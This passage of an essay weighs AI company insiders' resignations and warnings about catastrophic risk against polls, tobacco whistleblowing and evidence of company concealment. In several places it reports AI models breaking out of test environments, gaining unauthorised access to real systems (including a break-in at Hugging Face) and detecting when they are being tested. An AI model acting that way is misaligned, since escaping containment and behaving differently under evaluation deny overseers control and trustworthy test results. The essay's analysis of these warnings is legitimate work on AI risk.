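A second evaluation, *Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking Prevalence* (Farrelly and colleagues, 2005), avoided relying on teenagers' memories by using the number of advertisements that reached each media market. It combined these figures with surveys of about 50,000 students a year from 1997 to 2002.

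Smoking among the students fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002, and Farrelly and colleagues attributed about 22% of that fall, or about 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. In a 2009 study, they estimated that the campaign had kept roughly 450,000 adolescents from starting to smoke by 2004.

By this estimate, other things caused more than three quarters of the decline. Cigarette prices rose sharply after the settlement, several states ran their own campaigns, and teenage smoking had begun to fall before "truth" started. Comparing media markets helps separate the campaign's effect from that of national changes, but markets that got more advertisements could have differed in other ways that also reduced smoking. Some of the evaluators worked for the foundation that ran the campaign, which is another reason for caution. Still, an effect of one or two percentage points seems plausible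 for a large national campaign.

*The Theory of "Truth"* (Hersey and colleagues, 2005) examined how the campaign might work. Teenagers with more exposure to campaigns of this kind had more negative beliefs about the tobacco industry. Those beliefs were associated with more negative attitudes to smoking, which were associated with less smoking. These correlations fit the idea that anger at the companies changed behaviour, but some of the influence could run the other way. A teenager who decides not to smoke because her grandfather has emphysema may then become more willing to believe that the companies are villains.

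If the explanation is right, the campaign shows that a message can change feelings about a company and reduce use of its product without making the product seem much more dangerous. Most American teenagers in 2000 already knew that smoking was harmful. "Truth" gave them a reason to see smoking as giving in to a company that had lied to them, and refusing a cigarette as a small rebellion.

An AI insider's task differs from that of the "truth" campaign because many listeners are still unsure whether the danger is real, and one person can't avoid an AI catastrophe by refusing to use a chatbot. Anger would have to lead to votes, regulation or pressure on employers, which the "truth" evaluations didn't measure. Nobody ran a campaign with the same budget and advertising agency in which an expert simply said that smoking was riskier than the companies admitted.

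### What polls found after the September 2026 resignation

Several organisations polled Americans about AI within weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, but these polls cannot isolate the effect of his resignation because other AI news arrived at almost the same time. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, notes that soon after Coxon quit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to slow down, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. There had also been warnings about AI agents going out of control.

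The polls mostly asked about AI companies and their leaders, not former staff. The question closest to one about insiders was in a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, which the research firm Public First ran online on 13–15 September. About half said that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% called such statements marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

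The poll doesn't quite support Landymore's conclusion that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". Believing that a speaker is sincere is different from believing he is right, as the participants in Wood's experiment recognised, and people who fear AI may have feared it before any executive warned them about it.

The sincerity result is still surprising, because Americans generally don't trust these executives. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026) found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 24% had some or a lot. If both polls describe the same public, at least about a quarter of American adults distrust AI leaders but think their warnings are sincere. This fits the used-car experiments, in which a source became more convincing when he said something against his apparent interest. A departing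 researcher might be even more convincing because she has no product to promote, but the polls didn't test this.

It helps to separate belief in the danger, opinions of the companies and support for action. *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (International Business Times, 2026) covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll that also included questions about the companies.

| What people answered about | Result | Reported by |
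|---|---|---|
| The danger | 63% see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who call it almost certain | The Express Tribune |
| The danger | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| The companies | Nearly three in four say tech firms aren't doing enough to prevent harm | International Business Times |
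| The companies | 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Action | 86% support independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Action | 48% would pause development, 31% would continue | The Express Tribune |

These attitudes don't always go together. In the Quinnipiac poll, support for safety standards was 13 percentage points higher than concern about human survival, so at least 13% of adults want the standards without saying they are worried about extinction. An insider can therefore win support for regulation without convincing everyone of her estimate. In the Politico poll, however, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk but only 44% backed a pause. Among Harris voters, the figures were 70% and 58%.

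Support for drastic action also depends heavily on the other options a poll offers. Politico's respondents chose between pausing and continuing. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many of the people counted in the 48% figure might have chosen a slowdown if offered one, so a campaigner who cites it as support for a halt may be overstating that support.

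Whether concern about AI rose in September depends on the question asked. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a rapid increase, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious. But in the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had hardly changed since March. People may have become more worried about a catastrophe without changing their minds about the AI they use at work. By early October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), though that figure alone doesn't show whether opinion had changed.

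Loss of control was also not most people's main concern. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that the most common fears were losing jobs to AI, at 64%, and becoming mentally dependent on it, at 56%. Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees AI, but the Quinnipiac poll found a similar pattern, with 52% more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. An insider who warns that a model could escape human control is therefore raising the less common of these two worries.

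About three in five Britons have an unfavourable view of the big AI companies (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*), but tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular (YouGov, *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*). This is a rough comparison, but AI companies may have more reputation left to lose than cigarette makers do now if an insider proves that one of them lied about a serious danger.

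## AI researchers who left over a judgment of risk

Since 2024, several researchers have left OpenAI or Anthropic and said publicly that the companies are taking too great a risk with advanced AI. Most had no internal document to show and didn't claim their employer was hiding a particular danger. They were much like the engineer who thinks the chlorine tank is corroding, except that by late 2026 some people running AI companies were saying similar things.

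### What they said when they left

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He had co-led its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Nolan (2025) recounts in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that Leike had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, until they reached a "breaking point". Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had quit a month earlier. He thought the company was unprepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Goldman (2024) interviewed him that August for *Exodus at OpenAI*.

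Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He had led a team that worked on how the company and the world should prepare for AGI. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Brundage's farewell post did not overtly attack OpenAI, and that he credited its chief executive, Sam Altman, with commenting on a draft. Steven Adler, who had led safety work on product launches, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI.

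Anthropic largely avoided such criticism until 2026. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher there, resigned in February with a two-page letter about "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI, and said he planned to study poetry. Jacob Coxon followed in September. He had worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in *The Atlantic*. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his essay.

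The table sorts some of their claims by what an outsider could do with them.

| Who | Forecast | Judgment of culture or care | Claim that an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | None in his best-known remarks | Safety has "taken a backseat to shiny products" | He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders |
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI is "fairly close" to AGI | OpenAI is racing recklessly | Nearly half of its staff working on AGI safety have left |
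| Brundage | Catastrophic risks are "on the horizon" | No frontier lab is ready for AGI | OpenAI increasingly restricted what he could publish |
| Adler | The faster labs race, the less likely anyone solves alignment in time | Competition pushes every lab to speed up | No lab has a solution to alignment today |
| Sharma | "The world is in peril" | He constantly felt pressure to set aside what matters most | None that stands out |
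| Coxon | AI will soon be able to "hack anything" | Neither company is acting responsibly | People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade |
| Robinson | Failures will matter more as AI grows more capable | OpenAI falls short of the care needed | OpenAI failed to stop its AI going rogue in testing |

Judgments about a company's culture are harder to check than they sound. To test Leike's remark, an outsider would want to know how many people and computers OpenAI gave its safety teams, and how often managers overruled them. Even then, reasonable people could disagree about how much safety work is enough. Robinson was open about the fact that his criticism was a judgment. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but said OpenAI was failing to achieve the level of care "that I believe is needed".

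The firmest claim in Adler's post is that no lab has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue human goals. A lab that disagreed could publish its solution, and none has. But people who accept this claim can still reject the forecast he based on it, perhaps because they expect stronger models to help researchers find a solution.

In his best-known sentence, Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe everyone out before the decade is over. Outsiders can't check today whether AI will kill everyone, but they can ask the people building it what they think.

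Robinson's essay also proposed that AI companies learn from nuclear plants, using layers of backup and slow planning so that one human mistake can't lead to disaster. The engineers who resigned over reactor safety in 1976 might have questioned that example, since they had complained that a single fire could disable a reactor's backups. Still, outsiders can use the proposal to ask an AI company which single failure would let a model escape, as the nuclear regulator's staff asked about cables.

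### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Kokotajlo helped organise it. About half of the signers withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

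The letter said that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. It asked the companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other ways of raising concerns have failed. It mostly asked for permission to give warnings and contained little new evidence of danger.

In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the journalist Casey Newton wrote that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would probably be disappointed. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying *New York Times* article was about an allegedly untested release in Microsoft's Bing, and Microsoft denied the allegation. Newton also thought that such letters fail to connect broad worries to the companies' products and policies, and rarely explain what safe development would look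 like.

The signers said confidentiality agreements prevented them from revealing more, and Platformer accepted that this might be why the charges seemed so thin. But an outsider can't verify that explanation from the letter, because a researcher who knows something terrible and can't reveal it would sign the same letter as one who knows only what is already public.

Confidentiality also can't explain everything that was missing. It could have kept the signers from giving examples of reckless conduct, such as skipped tests or ignored objections. But OpenAI probably had no document in 2024 that would have proved that a future, far more capable system would escape human control. The signers could have offered arguments about that risk, which confidentiality agreements don't usually forbid. Newton preferred a 165-page paper that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the superalignment team,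 published on the same day. It described a path from existing models to superintelligence and the dangers along the way, though Newton found its hypotheses as untestable as ever.

OpenAI did not contest any particular fact in its reply either. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems", welcomed rigorous debate, and had an anonymous hotline that staff could use. OpenAI gave Goldman much the same statement in August, when Kokotajlo said that nearly half of the AGI safety staff had left.

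### Why colleagues could confirm Coxon's claim

Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. The first had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post. Leike's resignation had drawn about 6 million views and Sharma's about 1 million.

Those numbers are not evidence about AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had already said much the same thing, and that Coxon's posts arrived when the public was already angry about data centres and electricity bills. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim, true or false, more plausible simply because they keep hearing it.

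Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that people there sincerely think AI could wipe out humanity. He estimated the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Another colleague, Anthropic safety researcher Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", Lichtenberg reported.

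Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on AI oversight, wrote a longer reply in a personal capacity. He said that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He also said that researchers can "nudge" models towards better behaviour but have no method that reliably aligns them. As far as there is a plan, he wrote, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment work that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models.

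paddo argues that Hubinger's endorsement turned a resignation into a disclosure. That is true of Coxon's claim about what insiders believe, since people who still worked there had confirmed it under their own names. It isn't true of the danger itself. Hubinger gave a personal estimate and not a company forecast, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed, and nobody has measured the probability of an unprecedented event. Spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, so even if he is right, there is roughly a 95% chance that nothing of the kind happens in the first five. If it does happen, nobody will be left to give him credit.

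In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but also said it would be reckless to ignore people who had seen models that the public hadn't. Both points seem fair. Insiders know more than the public about what unreleased models can do, but it is less clear that they know more about whether such models will kill everyone, which also depends on how governments, rival companies and the models themselves behave later.

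Coxon also made fewer accusations than the headlines suggested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He worried about what it would do later, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His example of a present danger was that models often detect when researchers are testing them, which he called a daily fact of working with them. Other laboratories can test that claim. If it is true, a model's good behaviour in a safety test is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

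### Hype, money and regulatory capture

Coxon posted his warning shortly before Anthropic was due to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. Critics said AI companies use frightening claims to make their products seem powerful, raise their valuations and attract regulation that suits them. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw Hubinger's post as either deliberate fear marketing or a disastrous public relations mistake.

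Coxon answered the charge by saying he had left two months before any of his Anthropic stock would have vested. But he had worked there for only four months and still owned equity in OpenAI. He might profit if fear raised the value of AI companies, but he would lose money if his proposed ban on improving models took effect, so an outsider can learn little from his finances.

His short stay at Anthropic is a better reason for caution. He trained models and didn't work on alignment, so he probably knew less than Hubinger about the company's safety research. That matters if he is judging whether its precautions are adequate, but much less if he is reporting what his colleagues believe.

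The marketing theory fits the earlier departures poorly. Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety, which was unlikely to help market the company. Brundage said he left partly because people often dismiss warnings as hype "when they come from industry". OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his independent work, but Meyer reports that he hadn't decided whether to accept, since doing so might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

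Other critics pointed out that Coxon had planned the publicity. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post, and three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. paddo replied that anyone leaving with a message would arrange this. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called it "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign, and thought Coxon was sincere. The three GE engineers also planned their announcement with a campaigner, but that didn't make their claims about core sprays any less testable.

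Regulatory capture means an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. In this version of the charge, the leading AI companies want expensive safety rules because small rivals can't afford to comply. Readers argued about this in the comments on Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. One said that training a leading model already costs so much that the extra burden would hardly matter. Another replied that computer chips are a commodity, while complying with such rules would take an expensive, specialised legal department.

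The charge of self-interest is more plausible against companies than against the people who leave them. A departing researcher gains little if OpenAI faces fewer competitors. Some of the proposed remedies would also hurt the leading companies badly. Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, which would stop them from selling the better models that investors expect. But a ban that applied to every company would preserve the leaders' advantage, so an outsider can't rule out self-interest just because a policy seems likely to hurt the leaders.

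### Critics who think the forecast is wrong

None of these charges bears directly on whether AI is dangerous, but other critics have addressed that question. In 2024, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, three leading AI researchers, said that AGI was still decades away and that talk of AI threatening humanity was overhyped. Their timeline looks much weaker after two more years of rapid progress. Their view of the threat doesn't depend on that timeline, since very capable AI might still be controllable.

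Lambert accepts that AI could cause disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure, but thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He disagrees with people like Coxon mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work to build their successors. They think AI is already superhuman in some areas and already speeds up research, so each generation will help build a better one until progress outruns human control. Lambert expects the gains to be "lossy" because models remain poor at some kinds of reasoning and companies still need people to make decisions and allocate computers. He acknowledges that many insiders bet early on AI and were repeatedly right, but doesn't think this guarantees that they are right about what comes next.

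A commenter on his article objected that an OpenAI model had already broken into Hugging Face's systems without any self-improvement. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks loss of control requires superintelligence, though a break-in that people discovered and stopped is far less severe than extinction.

Newport, a computer scientist, also doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent. He blames the danger on giving agents hacking tools and few restrictions, then letting them run unsupervised for days. Yet he is angrier at the companies than most people who share Hubinger's fears, and wants them to stop developing such agents. So an outsider could reject Hubinger's estimate entirely and still support strict limits on the systems that worry him.

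### How widely staff share the worry

Several counts suggest that many insiders are worried, but each of them leaves people out.

Kokotajlo gave the oldest count in August 2024, when he said that only about 16 of about 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. This claim can be checked against OpenAI's staff records. The count is weaker evidence of what the people who left believed, because Kokotajlo couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. He suspected that most shared his own, and he described people "individually giving up" without coordinating. Nobody published the normal rate of departures from such teams. If a fifth of the group would have left anyway, that would account for six of the roughly 14 departures.

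His count also leaves out the people who stayed. Some had moved to other teams where they could continue similar work. Others may have been as worried as those who left, but thought they could do more good from inside. Leike and another departing safety researcher, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, went to Anthropic, which trains the same kind of models. Their moves suggest that they preferred Anthropic to OpenAI, not that they thought nobody should build advanced AI.

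After Coxon resigned, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) raised the question of whether he could have helped more by staying. Marks said he remained for that reason, as he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely. He and Hubinger stayed without being reassured about the risk, so outsiders cannot assume that everyone still at Anthropic is reassured.

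In the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, employees of several frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the automated development of AI. Lichtenberg says that more than 1,100 people signed, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Nolan (2026) puts the number above 1,300 in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

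Signing a letter alongside senior managers takes much less courage than resigning, so fear probably kept fewer people away. But some may have signed to please those managers. The letter lists only the people who agreed, not those who declined or never saw it. Signers also weren't asked how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and someone could sensibly sign a request for better tools whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%. Marks, who signed, says that many staff "desperately want to slow down", but the signatures alone can't show how strongly anyone feels.

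Axios reporters wrote in September 2026 that they had spent months talking with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and that these people sounded more and more worried. The reporters didn't name their sources or explain how they had found them. Anonymity lets people speak without fearing for their jobs, but it also keeps readers from learning what those people work on or what they have seen. Employees content with their company's precautions had little reason to contact a reporter.

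The best available comparison from outside the companies is a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. Nolan reports that the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control. Those figures are not far from Hubinger's, although his covered the next decade. The survey leaves out researchers who chose not to answer, and it predates most of the progress that now alarms insiders.

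This is good evidence that serious worry is common among people who build advanced AI, well beyond the handful who resigned. It doesn't show that a majority agree with Hubinger. Lambert thinks a "substantial group" of frontier lab employees hold views like Coxon's, but he isn't sure they are a majority. He also thinks many of them, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch because they spend their time among people who share their assumptions. Anthropic attracts people who take catastrophic risk seriously, so a thousand worried employees there would provide much less evidence than a thousand independent opinions. Kokotajlo made the opposite complaint about OpenAI, where he thought groupthink and financial incentives led staff to conclude that the company ought to win the race.

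### What the executives already concede

In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies swore that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, has put the risk as high as 20%. Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

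An AI insider has much less to expose than the tobacco whistleblower Jeffrey Wigand did. A memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried about catastrophe would only repeat his interviews. Some of the strongest evidence that dissenters cite also came from the companies. Huamani reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

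The remaining disagreement is about how large the risk is, which precautions would be adequate, and whether to keep building. Coxon and Amodei are closest on the size of the risk and much further apart on precautions and on stopping. paddo compares Coxon's posts with an essay Amodei published four days later. Coxon said solving the problem might require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing the technology "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon also objected that a private company shouldn't be making this decision for everyone else.

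They disagree partly because of the race between companies. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Whether that reasoning is sound depends on how much the company's participation changes the risk, not on how large the risk is. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 15% if a careful one does. If the careful company stays out, a careless one wins and the risk is 20%. If it joins, it has a 40% chance of winning, which lowers the overall risk to 18%, but it also pressures everyone to hurry. If that pressure adds one percentage point of risk, the total is 19% and the company was right to join, but if it adds three, the total is 21% and the company has made things worse.

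Two people could agree on every figure except Anthropic's effect on its rivals and still disagree about whether to resign. Nobody has a good way of measuring that effect, because nobody can observe how rival companies would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed. Adler thought competitive pressure had produced "a really bad equilibrium", in which a lab that wants to be responsible has to keep up with those that cut corners. He hoped labs would be candid about the regulation needed to stop it.

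The public may not hear these concessions as they were meant. Axios notes that inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can express great uncertainty, whereas hardly anybody would board a plane if the manufacturer's head of safety gave it a 10% chance of crashing. The public hasn't necessarily misunderstood. The comparison with a plane is reasonable if Hubinger means his figure literally, and if he doesn't, he should probably give a different figure.

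### Whether companies are less candid than their staff

Coxon made one accusation of concealment. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, the public has been hearing a milder version of what insiders think, and part of the case concerns a hidden internal estimate of the risk.

Some of the evidence supports him. When Brundage wrote in October 2024 that no frontier lab was ready for AGI, he added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. Two months earlier, OpenAI had responded to Kokotajlo by saying it was proud of its safe systems. Kokotajlo also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish about risk, which fits Brundage's complaint about restrictions. Amodei, the head of a leading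 AI company, said in September 2026 that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, but he was accusing the industry as a whole and didn't identify a false statement that anyone could check.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is higher than Hubinger's minimum of 10% for the death of all humans within a decade. There is no sign in these numbers that Amodei was playing down the risk, but the comparison is rough because "really, really badly" could cover much milder outcomes.

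A gap is easier to see in what the companies say about their ability to manage the danger. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, while the head of its alignment science team was telling the public that the company had no plan for superintelligence. Both statements could be true, since a company can be more careful than its rivals and still not know how to solve the problem. But someone who read only the official statement would have been much more reassured. This looks like selective emphasis, which is common in corporate statements and less serious than what the cigarette companies did.

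Hubinger's post also weakens the accusation somewhat, because a company trying to hide its staff's fears would be unlikely to want him to publish them. The evidence about OpenAI is less reassuring. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" but gave no comparable estimate.

Coxon didn't name any executives or describe a particular conversation, so his accusation rests on his word. An independent organisation could test it by anonymously surveying executives and staff at each company about the probability of the same outcome by the same date, then comparing the answers with the executives' public statements. If it also asked about seniority, it could check whether Marks is right that the most senior people are the most afraid.

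## AI disclosures of hidden facts and broken promises

A few AI insiders have made accusations that outsiders could check, saying their companies hid facts or broke promises, and companies have since confirmed some of these claims. Nearly all of the accusations concern OpenAI, and most provide little evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

### The agreements that OpenAI's leavers signed

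When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement never to criticise it. He refused, expecting to lose equity he had already earned. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, puts the amount at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth.

Vox obtained the agreement in May and reported that it also forbade departing employees to mention that it existed. The report exposed something OpenAI had concealed. The company knew about the contract and required everyone who signed it to keep it secret, and anyone could read it once it was out.

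Sam Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman a year earlier, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity. His signature is stronger evidence of knowledge than the Yeaman memo was against Brown & Williamson's Thomas Sandefur, who might never have seen it, though executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely. OpenAI removed the clause and told former staff it wouldn't enforce it.

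The agreements make former employees' silence much less reassuring, though they don't show that AI is dangerous. AIWI repeats a forum post's estimate that the agreements covered more than 500 former employees. Suppose 5% of 500 former employees, or 25 people, were alarmed enough to speak out, but nine in ten of those kept quiet to protect their equity. The public would hear from two or three critics and might conclude that only about 0.5% of former employees were alarmed.

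*The Washington Post* reported that unnamed insiders complained to the SEC, the financial regulator, in July 2024. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such reports and that it had already changed its exit terms. The SEC could settle most of the dispute by reading the contracts. But the complaint alone doesn't establish that the allegations are true, and the agency usually doesn't disclose whether it is investigating.

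### Microsoft's tests in India

Kokotajlo also told *The New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4, then an unreleased OpenAI model, in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve such releases, and Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft didn't get the board's approval.

Microsoft denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later told the newspaper that some had included results from an early version of the model, and that the board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand. Kokotajlo was therefore right that the procedure had been broken, even though he had no document and was relying on what colleagues had told him.

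This is the clearest broken promise by a frontier AI company in these cases, though the danger was probably small, since GPT-4 was weak by the standards of 2026. Platformer complained at the time that the "Right to Warn" signers offered few details, but the main detail Kokotajlo offered proved correct.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up Jan Leike's Superalignment team and promised it, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike resigned ten months later and wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" (Salib, 2024, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*). OpenAI disbanded the team almost immediately.

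Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team never came close to its 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Another Fortune article (2024) reported that OpenAI's technology chief, Mira Murati, frequently had to settle arguments between safety-minded researchers and the commercial team. Altman responded to Leike's resignation by agreeing that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" on safety, which doesn't address whether the company kept its promise.

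The promise is hard to check, partly because people describe it differently. Suppose OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023 and had 50,000 a year later. The promise would amount to 2,000 chips, a fifth of the first figure. But someone who remembered it as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power, which is roughly how Salib describes it, would expect 10,000. A team with 1,000 chips would have too few on either reading, but a team with 3,000 would have too few only on the broader one. OpenAI could also argue that it had three more years to deliver, or that other safety teams' computing power should count.

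OpenAI's usage records could settle much of this, but no public accounting seems to exist. For now, the shortfall is probably a broken promise, based on Leike's short remark and anonymous sources.

Salib goes further and argues that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. Even if its managers had honestly become less worried, he says, disbanding the team so soon would be irresponsible. He may be right, but that is a judgment about how much caution the risk requires. An outsider who disagrees with him could still think OpenAI should have kept its promise.

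### A break-in and a dispute about economics

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology from staff discussions. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. *The New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024.

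OpenAI confirmed the break-in and said it had dealt with it. People still disagree about whether the company should have told anyone else. Companies usually announce a break-in when it exposes their customers, and this one apparently didn't. But OpenAI had told the public that its technology could be extremely dangerous, so people could reasonably expect to hear that somebody had stolen information about it. I would tentatively call this revealed concealment.

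Leopold Aschenbrenner had warned the board in a memo that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. His warning was a disputed judgment about risk, and the break-in was a fact that partly supported it. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that the main official reason was that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers, and that OpenAI objected only to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner said he had removed the confidential parts and that the company was really punishing him for the memo. As of June 2024, Zvi had seen no denial, but OpenAI told *The New York Times* the following month that the security concerns hadn't led to his departure.

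Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in 2025. According to *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, he complained that the company was drifting from impartial research towards work that promoted it. WIRED, which first reported his exit, cited people who said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. A senior executive told staff that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish papers about them, and the company said its economic research was rigorous.

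AIWI's claim that OpenAI "suppressed" the research is too strong for the evidence. Nobody has published a draft that managers blocked, or an email telling an economist to drop an unwelcome result. Such a document would make this a clear case of a hidden internal estimate, because readers could compare what the economists had found with what OpenAI released. For now the case is uncertain, and it concerns jobs rather than catastrophe.

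### What Frances Haugen could show

None of these insiders had anything like the collection of documents that Frances Haugen copied at Facebook and gave to *The Wall Street Journal*, the SEC and Congress in 2021. One slide from the company's research on how its Instagram app affected teenagers read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

Facebook replied, fairly, that this figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on most of the other issues in the survey, more teenagers said Instagram helped them than said it hurt them. A survey of how girls think an app affects them is also weak evidence that the app causes harm. But the slide proved that Facebook's researchers were worried and that the company hadn't told the public, which makes it a hidden internal estimate.

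Facebook could argue about what the Instagram survey meant, but it had no comparable answer to another of Haugen's documents, which was much more damaging evidence of concealment. It concerned a programme that exempted some prominent users from Facebook's normal rules. Facebook had told its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its decisions about posts, that the programme affected only a small number of decisions. The document showed that it covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The board then complained that Facebook hadn't been fully forthcoming.

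The European Union proposed its Digital Services Act in December 2020, and Britain published a draft of its Online Safety Act in May 2021, both months before Haugen came forward. AIWI credits her testimony with directly shaping the two laws. She may well have helped to strengthen or pass them, but her effect is easy to exaggerate because both were already under way.

An AI insider could disclose similar documents showing that a model failed a safety test or that the company's records contradict what it told a regulator.

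### What OpenAI reported about its own agents

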